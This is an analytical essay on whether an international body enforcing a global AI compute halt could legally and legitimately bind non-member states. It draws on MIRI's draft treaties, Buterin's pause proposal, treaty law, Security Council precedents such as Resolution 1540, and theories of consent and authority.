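# Binding non-member states to a global AI compute halt

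## The proposed compute halt and the states outside it

A global compute halt is a coordinated worldwide stop to, or cap on, large-scale AI computing. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of this capacity is now in specialised chips in data centres. Several writers who fear that people will lose control of advanced AI have proposed an international organisation (a "halt body") that could order a halt, check that states observe it and eventually lift it. No such body exists, though some of the proposals are quite detailed.

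Any proposed compute halt has to deal with states that would not join. If a country has not signed, an exporting government could refuse to license sales of AI chips to its universities because they are outside the agreement. Chips already in the country's data centres could stop working because organisations abroad did not issue that week's authorisation. Its government could truthfully object that it never agreed to these restrictions, and the objection has weight because states normally owe treaty duties only if they consented to them. Advocates of a halt answer that one reckless project could kill people in every country, including those that signed. The difficulty is deciding which measures this argument justifies. Disabling chips a state already owns is a much more severe measure than refusing to sell it new ones, and bombing its data centre is more severe still.

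### Why chips are the point of control

AI chips are easier to track than software, because anyone can copy software and the copies are hard to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the chips are expensive and specialised, and that a frontier developer needs thousands of them. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

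Only a few companies are also involved in making the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, NVIDIA designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is another bottleneck. A government with authority over one of these firms can therefore cut off a distant country's chip supply without acting inside that country. China has its own chipmakers and could withstand a cutoff longer than most countries.

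### Buterin's "soft pause"

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a temporary pause in *d/acc* on 5 January 2025 (Buterin, 2025). He wants a standing ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. He would rather make people legally liable for the damage their AI systems do, but would support the pause if liability proved too weak.

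Governments could partly enforce a compute halt by registering hardware and verifying its location. A more ambitious version would give each new industrial AI chip a trusted module that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the signatories would have no practical way to authorize one without authorizing all of them. Buterin wants this restriction because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from the safety rules they pass. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

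Because a chip needs all three signatures to run, any one of the bodies could start a pause by refusing or failing to sign, and ending the pause would take all three. A state with no say in any of these bodies would be subject to that decision just as their members are. Buterin does not specify which bodies these would be or how states would be represented in them.

He recognises the problem of unwilling states. He objects to a plan in which the United States races ahead and then forces China to accept a cap, and says that if limits are necessary it seems better "to limit everyone on an equal footing". He also hopes to avoid "draconian measures on small countries against their will", which he thinks possible because the scheme covers only industrial hardware and can tolerate a remainder of 1 to 10 per cent. That would spare a small country with a few old chips, but not one that had just bought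 a modern cluster, whose chips would stop along with everyone else's. Equal treatment is a good reply to a state that complains of discrimination, but it does not answer a state that complains it was never asked.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's two proposals would rely more on inspectors and law than on an off switch. They set nearly the same technical limits but have very different councils.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration, so its omissions may be unintentional. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member state would have one vote in the agency's general conference, which would elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, with seats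 spread across world regions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would hold the other seats, without a veto. Most council decisions, including the approval of surprise inspections, would need a simple majority. A two-thirds majority would be needed to appoint or recall the agency's director or to allow exceptions to the limits on training. In an urgent case, the director could change the technical limits immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

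In the November 2025 report, by contrast, the council begins with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is realistic, because these two countries lead the field, and faster, because fewer governments would have to agree to a change. They allow for adding other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, though MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two countries. The council decides by unanimous consensus, so each of the two has a veto, and only the council can approve amendments.

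A government that joined under the online draft would get a vote in the conference and a chance at an elected seat. Under the November report, it might get access to chips but no seat on the council, so joining would amount to agreeing to let the United States and China decide. A government could share all of MIRI's fears about AI and still reasonably refuse those terms. Both drafts would keep AI chips from non-members and, as a last resort, permit attacks on superintelligence projects in their territory.

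The limits are low enough that a country could exceed them without trying to build superintelligence. Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a run takes, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They also require members to place any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stays under the cluster limit could hardly break the training ban by accident. But MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January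 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Control over chips also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, below the level at which the drafts require any report. MIRI would slow this down by restricting research into better training methods, but a non-member would not have accepted that restriction, and its researchers could go on publishing. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, and he calls his own pause a temporary stopgap, while MIRI has in mind a halt that could last decades. A longer halt would have to cover smaller machines, and so would impose more on states that never accepted it.

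### Who would be outside

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if those offers fail. They also insist that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. On this view, even a few states outside the halt would be a serious problem. Those states would differ, however, and an argument for constraining one may not apply to another.

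Many states own few AI chips or none. Such a state poses no present danger to anyone, and a halt body would take away nothing it now has. But the state would lose the chance to buy chips for a hospital system or national language model that it might have built in five years' time. Its complaint is about development, and about who decides when poorer countries may have a technology that richer ones already use.

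A compliant abstainer is a state that keeps within every limit but declines to sign, perhaps because it objects to the make-up of the council or will not admit foreign inspectors. A halt body that denies it chips cannot cite a violation, so it has to argue that others cannot verify the state's compliance. Without inspections, they have only the state's word and whatever their satellites and spies can find. The dispute is mostly about how much proof a government owes its neighbours.

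A holdout with large clusters can train above the limit, and either does so or reserves the right to. The argument from danger applies most strongly to such a state, but the gentler tools are least effective against it because an export ban can't block chips it already has. Unless those chips contain something like Buterin's module, the remaining options are economic pressure, sabotage and force.

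The last type of state joins and later withdraws. Under the online draft, it could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Because it agreed to those exit terms when it joined, other governments would have an argument against it that they lack against a state that never signed. Both types of state have acquired nuclear weapons. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that India, Pakistan and Israel did so without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it.

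A state outside the halt can change type quickly. A country with no chips becomes a possible holdout after one large purchase. A cautious halt body therefore has a reason to treat all outside states the same from the start, which the harmless ones would have reason to resent.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether a halt body could do these things legitimately depends on what "legitimate" means. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make rules or use coercion, and in the sociological sense if the people and governments under its rules believe it has that right. An opinion survey could settle whether the body is legitimate in the second sense, but not in the first.

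Whether a council has the right to enforce a halt is a separate question from whether people believe it does. A two-member council might be justified in stopping a dangerous project in a country even if the whole population regards the council as a cartel. Most governments might also defer to a fifteen-seat council because it looks like the United Nations, even if it has no right to command them. The governments that control the chip supply could enforce an embargo whatever anyone thought of it, but that power is not evidence that they have the right to use it.

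What others may do to a state without its agreement is a question of moral legitimacy, but the answer depends partly on whether people believe the halt body is legitimate. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on intelligence services and police forces in many countries to locate chips and catch smugglers. If most of the world thought the halt body had no right to give orders, officials would ignore more violations, and a halt that fails to prevent the danger loses much of its justification for coercing anybody.

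### The political situation in late 2026

Governments are a long way from creating a body to oversee a halt. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will was missing, and the United States, the most relevant government, has since spoken against the idea. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. At the same summit, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control.

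In September the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official channel resembles an early step on MIRI's proposed path to its agreement. However, MIRI's step includes advance notice of major training runs, and neither government has announced plans for such notice or for a cap on compute.

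Decisions about chips already affect third countries that had no part in making them. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, a new American rule required licences for advanced AI chips bound for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

AI companies have moved further than governments, though not towards a halt. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. On the same day OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported both announcements. Amodei wants Congress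 to require a slower pace by law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out his principles for that law, which include no global authority. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence. Either law would leave other countries to regulate their own projects.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes. The first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build it first. His objection assumes that some states would keep developing AI during a halt. To answer it, advocates of a halt would have to show that they could stop those states too, and that they would have the right to do so.

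## What treaty law and the UN Charter allow

If the United States and China signed a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, Brazil would have no obligations under it if it hadn't joined. This is the pacta tertiis rule, named after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. It is set out in Articles 34 to 38 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the main code on how states make and end treaties. Hardly anyone disputes the principle. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the sister convention for international organisations, notes that the UN commission drafting the rule argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions. To bind a non-member, a halt body would need one of those exceptions, or would have to show that the state had already agreed in some other way.

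### What the consent rule blocks

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 is stricter about duties. The parties must have intended to create the duty, and the outside state must accept it expressly and in writing, so silence is never enough. A state that hasn't joined the treaty could stay under every compute limit for ten years and still be free to exceed them afterwards.

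A government could accept the cap by letter without joining the treaty, perhaps in return for chips. Under Article 37, the members would then need its agreement to change that duty, unless the letter provided otherwise. A letter signed under economic pressure would probably still be binding, because Article 52 voids only treaties concluded because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the Vienna conference, a group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states tried to extend the article to economic and political pressure, but they got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

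The rule protects an outsider from duties but not from harm. Members of a halt treaty can promise one another not to sell chips to outsiders. An outsider then loses the trade but has no new obligation, and any complaint must rest on other law, such as a trade agreement.

But the treaty also gives its members no new rights against the outsider. In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, the United States claimed an island that Spain had purported to cede to it in 1898. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded the island to the Netherlands because Spain could not transfer rights that belonged to someone else. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could not authorise each other to enter a third country's data centre. Disabling that country's chips from abroad, if unlawful before the treaty, would remain unlawful.

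When a state joins a treaty and later withdraws, Article 70 frees it from future performance but preserves obligations that had already arisen, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The exit terms in MIRI's online draft, which require a state to give up its large clusters before leaving, would thus be enforceable against it as a promise. A promise to stay under the training cap forever would be harder to defend, since it would leave little of the right to withdraw.

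### Whether a halt could become customary law

Under Article 38, a rule that begins in a treaty can later bind non-member states as customary law. Customary law needs a general practice among states and evidence that they follow it because they think the law requires it.

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, explained how a treaty rule can become custom that binds states outside the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. They argued that the method had become custom, but the court rejected the argument. It accepted that custom could form quickly, but required that the rule be general in character, that the practice be extensive and virtually uniform, and that the states with the most at stake take part.

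A compute cap would fail this test today. States have no practice of observing one, and a country that trains no large models because it has no chips is not following a rule. The states with the most at stake are those with large clusters, so one big holdout would count for more than dozens of countries with no clusters. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that an agency's director can change for thirty days also looks more like a regulation than a general rule of law. A broader principle, such as that no state may allow a project aimed at superintelligence, would have a better chance of passing and could build on the existing customary duty not to harm other states.

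Advocates of a halt could point to outer space as evidence that customary law can form quickly. Sputnik flew over other countries in 1957 without protest, and by 1963 the UN General Assembly had unanimously declared space open to all countries and not subject to national claims. Some lawyers called this "instant" custom. However, both countries then able to reach orbit wanted those rules, whereas a compute halt would require the leading countries to give up something they are racing to build.

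Arms control is a closer comparison, but it offers little support for binding non-members through custom. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. In 1996 the court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty comprehensively banned the threat or use of nuclear weapons, although no state had used one in war for half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel still deny that it binds them. If near-universal membership and decades of fear have not produced a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, a halt treaty could hardly produce one on training runs within a few years.

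Even if a custom did form, a determined holdout could probably escape it as a "persistent objector", a state that is not bound by a rule because it objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. The ICJ applied this idea in 1951, when it held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. Donald Trump's statement at Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI is the kind of objection that would count, if later governments kept it up. A state that stayed silent, perhaps because it had no AI industry yet, would lose this defence.

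A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that allow no exceptions, by persistently objecting to it. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a rule has this status if "the international community of States as a whole" accepts that it allows no exceptions. A very large and representative majority of states is enough, so one or two holdouts cannot block it. The UN's International Law Commission listed eight examples in 2022, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. A compute halt is an odd candidate because its advocates mean to lift it someday and MIRI's online draft lets the council grant exceptions to the training limits.

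Peremptory norms are more of a danger to a halt treaty than a help. A treaty is void if it conflicts with one when states conclude it, and under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, none of its provisions can survive separately. If members agreed to bomb data centres where the UN Charter gave them no right to use force (it might in self-defence), the treaty would conflict with the ban on aggression, which is a peremptory norm. The whole treaty could then be void, including the caps members had placed on themselves.

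### Treaties said to hold against everyone

Some lawyers think certain treaties create an "objective regime", a status that all states must respect. Most of their examples concern places, such as international canals or demilitarised islands.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is often cited as a precedent. Twelve governments agreed to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes and to freeze their territorial claims. In Article X, each promised to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to ensure that nobody, including non-members, acted there against the treaty's principles. For decades hardly any non-member tested the arrangement, but the members had made this promise to each other. Malaysia, then a non-member, attacked the treaty at the UN from the early 1980s as the work of an exclusive club, and joined only in 2011. Its long campaign suggests that other non-members stayed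 silent more because of the cost of going to Antarctica than because they felt obliged to comply.

The ICJ's Reparation opinion of 1949 seems at first to be more helpful to a halt body. After members of an armed group assassinated the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could bring a claim against the responsible state, even one that, like Israel at the time, was not a member. The court said it could, because fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create an organisation with "objective international personality", meaning that it existed in law for non-members too.

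A halt body backed by most of the world's states could use this precedent to sign agreements with non-members and bring claims against them. An organisation of two members would find this harder. But the opinion concerns who may bring a claim. The UN wanted compensation for a breach of duties that states already owed under general law, and the opinion does not allow an organisation to create new duties for a state that never joined.

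In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, the International Law Commission's rapporteur, proposed an article on objective regimes. It would have let a treaty create general obligations for a region, a waterway or another area if the parties meant it to serve the general interest. Outsiders who failed to protest within a set number of years would count as having accepted the regime. The Commission dropped the idea as too controversial and explained the known cases through consent and custom instead. Lawyers who doubt the category still argue that a separate doctrine adds nothing if outsiders respect a canal treaty because they use the canal on its terms, or because custom has grown up around it.

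Waldock's proposal would not have helped a halt body, because it required any state with authority over the territory in question to be a party or to consent. A data centre in a non-member's capital is under the non-member's authority, so the proposal would have applied only if the non-member consented.

### Consent given in advance

A better argument for binding outsiders rests on the UN Charter, which nearly all of them accepted long ago. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 39 lets the Council determine that something threatens the peace and decide what measures to take. If it found that uncontrolled AI development was such a threat, it could order every member to observe a cap, and the Charter would oblige even members that never signed the halt treaty to comply.

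Article 103 strengthens this argument because it makes Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. In 1992, Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two of its own nationals for the Lockerbie bombing, but the Council ordered it to hand them over. The ICJ refused to protect the claimed right while the case was pending, because the Council's order appeared to prevail. A halt treaty would have this priority only if the Council turned its terms into a decision.

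The first premise, that states accepted Article 25, is true of 193 governments. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has had no seat since 1971. Of the 193, 51 were founding members, and the rest joined on terms already fixed. The Charter also has no withdrawal clause. When Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and came back the next year, the UN treated it as having only stopped cooperating. Agreement on such terms counts in law, though its moral force is a question for theories of political authority. Members promised to carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", which leaves room to argue that some decisions exceed the Security Council's powers.

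The second premise is also fairly secure. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace, and it has never limited such findings to invasions. The Charter doesn't require a threat to be imminent. The Council's members decide what counts as a threat, and no court routinely reviews their decision, so they could act even if a sceptical government objected that the danger from superintelligence is a forecast about which experts disagree.

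The third premise, that the Council may impose general rules, is the most disputed. The drafters of the Charter gave the Council emergency powers, and governments had long made general law by treaty. Marschik argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2005) that until 2001 even the Council's boldest measures, such as setting up war crimes tribunals, responded to a conflict in a particular place. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Resolution 1373 imposed general and abstract duties against terrorism on all states, including several from a convention on terrorist financing that few states had then ratified. Some writers began to call the Council a world legislator. Talmon considered such claims revolutionary in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), because lawyers had long agreed that no international legislature existed.

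### The dispute over Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council again imposed duties on all states, this time through *Resolution 1540 (2004)* on weapons of mass destruction. All states must outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors such as terrorists. They must also secure sensitive materials, police their borders and maintain export controls with penalties for violations. These duties apply equally to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* calls Resolution 1540 another "legislative" resolution, in a field that states usually settle by agreement.

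More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak on the draft at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), and nearly everyone supported its aim. The Philippine delegate, who spoke first, said "Those who are bound should be heard" and observed that his country had no such weapons to spread but would carry the same obligations as those that did.

Pakistan disputed two of the argument's premises. Its ambassador questioned whether the Council could prescribe legislation at all, and said the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons was real but not imminent, and so not a threat to peace under Article 39. India agreed that time was short, but would not accept duties from treaties it had not signed or outside standards on matters for its own parliament. It also asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Indonesia argued that legal obligations could arise only voluntarily, and Cuba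 argued that states had to help make and ratify them. When the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) resumed in the afternoon, Nepal's delegate warned the Council against acting as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Egypt denied that the Charter gave the Council legislative authority, and Mexico worried about setting a precedent for other new issues.

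Several sponsors answered that the matter was urgent. Britain's delegate argued that only the Council had the necessary speed and authority, and that treaty talks might take years or fail. He cited the sarin attack on the Tokyo metro and Osama bin Laden's claim that acquiring nuclear weapons was a duty. Spain openly described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community". Others stressed the resolution's limits. France pointed out that each state would choose its own laws and penalties, and the United States promised that the resolution would not force any state to adopt a treaty it had not joined. Britain added that any enforcement would need a new decision.

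A middle group of states accepted that the Council could legislate, but only as an exception. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate but supported action because the threat was serious and the law had a gap. Switzerland wanted a provisional arrangement, subject to review. South Korea called for caution. New Zealand wanted work on a treaty to begin at once, and it also welcomed the draft because it would restrain states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the disarmament treaties. A government that wanted to bind holdouts to a compute halt would make the same argument.

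Six days later, at its *4956th meeting* (2004), the UN Security Council adopted the resolution 15 to 0. Pakistan voted in favour after three revisions, while insisting that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". It read the binding duties as limited to five paragraphs and announced that it would accept no inspection of its nuclear facilities. The unanimous vote is good evidence that the resolution binds, but weaker evidence that the Council has a general power to legislate, since Pakistan denied that power as it voted. Lawyers also have not settled where the power would begin. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, complains that writers apply the word "legislative" by "using-your-gut", without defining it. Still, the Council has continued to make such rules. In 2014 it unanimously required all states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism.

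States were slow to comply at first. They were supposed to report within six months, but by April 2006 only 129 of 191 members had done so. By 2022 about 185 of 193 had reported, though North Korea had not. The reports list the laws governments have adopted but contain much less about whether officials enforce them. Pakistan and India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both passed laws that did much of what the resolution required. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The timing is weak evidence that the resolution prompted these laws, because Pakistan had just exposed a smuggling network run by its own nationals and India was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States.

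Resolution 1540 is a good precedent for part of a halt. Following its model, the Council could require every state to register large clusters, control exports of AI chips and stop private companies from training above a limit. Putting a limit on governments themselves would go much further. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If a compute resolution copied this definition, a government could exempt a laboratory by authorising its project.

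The precedents for limiting what states themselves may do are orders to particular countries. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, although Iran claimed a treaty right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Iran rejected the demand and continued enriching. The order is the closest precedent for a compulsory halt on a civilian technology, and it shows that an activity can continue much as before despite a binding decision.

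### What advance consent is worth without a veto

All UN members agreed in advance to obey the Security Council's decisions, but each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council could therefore bind Brazil or Singapore to a compute halt against its will, but not the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

*Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* calls India the most prominent case of the Council's democratic deficit because it is the most populous country without a permanent seat. The paper also says Resolution 1373 played a substantial role in India's debate over its own anti-terrorism laws. India spoke in 2004 but had no vote.

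States without a veto have some influence. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, so seven of the ten elected members can stop one by abstaining together. In 2004 the sponsors also changed the text after consultation, adding a reference to disarmament and, at Pakistan's request, grouping the binding paragraphs together. But according to Pakistan's ambassador, the permanent members had already negotiated among themselves for five months by then. China, which had a veto, got a reference to interdiction removed.

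A Security Council resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council passes another to cancel it, and any permanent member can veto that. David Caron, an American international lawyer, named this the reverse veto in 1993. One permanent member could use it to keep a compute cap in place for every state after the other fourteen Council members had concluded that the danger was over. When the Council negotiated Resolution 1540 in 2004, Algeria asked for a sunset clause on the monitoring committee, and Nigeria wanted the whole resolution to be temporary. The Council limited the committee to two years but set no expiry date for the duties the resolution imposed. The committee was still working in 2022, when, according to the United Nations, it completed a comprehensive review of how states were carrying out the resolution. The Council then extended its mandate to 2032. A government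 without a veto would have good reason to insist that any compute halt lapse on a fixed date unless the Council voted to renew it.

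## Does authority over a state require its consent?

The UN Security Council could legally order Brazil to observe a compute cap because Brazil accepted the Charter in 1945. That acceptance gives the Council moral authority over Brazil only if such authority comes from consent, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. If consent isn't necessary, a halt body might have a right to obedience from states that never joined it. Otherwise, the body would need some other justification for any action it took against them.

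### The argument for consent

Authority is more than power because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, an institution with a "right to rule" creates moral duties that do not depend on the content of a particular rule. A state under a halt body's authority would have some duty to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP even if it believed, correctly, that ten times as much was safe. Strong enough reasons could outweigh that duty.

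The argument for consent starts from the equality of states, which the UN Charter affirms in Article 2. China is far more powerful than Nauru, but its officials have no right to tell Nauruans how to run their country. Equals have no natural authority over one another. If a state owes obedience to another state, or to a body that other states created, something must have produced that duty, most obviously the state's own agreement. On this argument, a state that has not agreed to obey the halt body would owe it no obedience.

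States are not people, so we still need a reason why their equality matters. The usual one is self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political status and pursue their own development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that international law, in recognising this right, accepted that people prefer their own bad rulers to foreign ones, even when the foreigners have some claim to be more competent. A government's consent matters because it is one way a people keeps control of its affairs. Former colonies have particular reason to insist on consent, since colonial governments also claimed to rule for the general good. Requiring consent also protects people in weak states, whose interests stronger governments could otherwise override in the name of whatever principle they favoured.

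### Doubts about what consent proves

Some rules seem to bind states that never agreed to them. A country that became independent in the 1960s had to respect customary international law from its first day, although it had no part in making that law. A defender of consent could deny that those rules have moral authority over the new country, but a better reply is that certain duties, such as the duty not to invade a neighbour, bind everyone without any authority having imposed them. This reply preserves the claim that authority requires consent, but a halt body could then claim that the duty not to endanger the rest of the world also binds states without their consent.

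Consent given under pressure is also weak evidence that a state accepts an institution's authority. In *Against Consent*, Andrew Guzman (2012) discusses the intellectual property agreement that developing countries accepted in the 1990s as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization. Most would have preferred to do without it. On one reading, they accepted it in return for better access to foreign markets. On a less flattering reading, they had to accept it or be shut out, because the new organisation was replacing the old trading system.

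A halt agreement would present a similar choice. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A country that can buy such chips today would have to join or stop buying them. Its signature would probably be legally valid, but it would be weak evidence that the country accepted the right of the United States and China to govern its use of AI.

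The American philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, argues that the system's legitimacy rests on justice and that state consent cannot provide it, partly because many governments do not represent the people for whom they sign. It is hard to see why a military junta's signature should create a moral duty for people who had no say in it. Guzman accepts that this is a serious problem, but thinks other states have to treat governments as representatives unless they are willing to examine how those governments work at home.

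The objection that a dictator does not represent his people applies to his refusal of a treaty as much as to his signature on one. If he rejects a halt to protect a company that his family owns, his refusal is weak evidence of what his people want. But foreign officials do not represent his people either, so the objection does not give the body running the halt authority over them.

### What a veto for every state costs

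Guzman mainly objects that a consent requirement lets one state block an agreement that would benefit the rest. He gives the example of a country whose factory pollution drifts over its neighbour. Cleaner factories might benefit the two countries taken together, but the polluter would bear all the costs and receive only some of the benefits, so it refuses to consent.

Suppose a halt changes the welfare of each state *i* by an amount *bᵢ*. A consent rule allows the halt only if *bᵢ* ≥ 0 for every state. If at least one state also gains, economists call the change a Pareto improvement. The halt benefits states as a group if the sum of all the *bᵢ* is positive, even if some states lose, which is known as a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. If ten states would each gain 5 and an eleventh would lose 20, the total gain is 30, but the eleventh can block the halt. If each of the ten paid the eleventh 2,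 each would still gain 3 and the eleventh would be no worse off. In practice, these bargains become harder as more states take part, and a state whose signature is required can demand much more than it stands to lose.

One country's refusal may do more harm to a halt than to other agreements. A climate treaty can still reduce emissions if one country stays out, whereas MIRI believes that a single superintelligence project anywhere could lead to catastrophe. But governments disagree about how large this danger is, and therefore about whether a halt would do more good than harm. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will expect a halt to make most countries poorer. Guzman concedes that unanimous consent is the best available evidence that a rule does more good than harm. A council that acts without that consent needs another way to find out if its decision is wrong.

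He is less impressed by the argument that states will ignore rules they never accepted. War crimes are common even though international law forbids them, but the prohibition is worth having if it prevents some. This reply works less well for a halt, because if one violation could be fatal, a rule that most states obey might achieve little.

Guzman also points out that hardly anyone would want a national parliament to need unanimity, because a small minority could then block any law. But citizens who are outvoted usually had a vote, whereas a non-member of a halt body had none. Guzman's fairly modest remedy is for states to give more weight to the non-binding standards and rulings of international organisations and tribunals. He doesn't propose that a majority should coerce the rest.

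Keeping the consent requirement may not protect weak states. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined whether international law was moving away from consent in competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. He found that the law had kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, often in strongly hierarchical ways. In terrorist financing, for instance, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, publicly lists countries with weak controls, whether or not they are members. Banks then become wary of doing business there.

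Benvenisti and Downs point out in *Comment on Nico Krisch* that Krisch's article is mainly descriptive and doesn't show that consent ought to matter less. It does suggest that powerful governments that cannot get a treaty may act through a club instead. Guzman notes that the oil exporters' cartel OPEC already harms most countries outside it without asking for their agreement. A group of chip exporters could do the same without breaching the consent rule.

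### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, set out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), does not base authority on consent. Raz held that an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. It has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. Its orders then replace their own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh.

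Raz later made explicit that authority also requires a matter where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A pharmacist may have authority over which drug a patient takes, but a matchmaker has none over whom the patient marries, however good the matchmaker's record. For Raz, an agreement to obey an authority binds only if the authority meets these conditions independently of the agreement.

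A halt body could meet Raz's conditions for authority in some cases. Every government already has strong reasons to prevent a laboratory on its territory from killing people at home or abroad. Few governments can judge a frontier model well, but under the November draft the halt body's technical staff would review training code before large runs, test new models and receive intelligence from member states. States also need to observe the same limit, because under separate limits each government would worry about being overtaken by one with a laxer limit. A government that followed the body's limit might therefore protect its people better than one that set its own. On Raz's account, a government that mistakenly dismissed the danger could still be under the body's authority.

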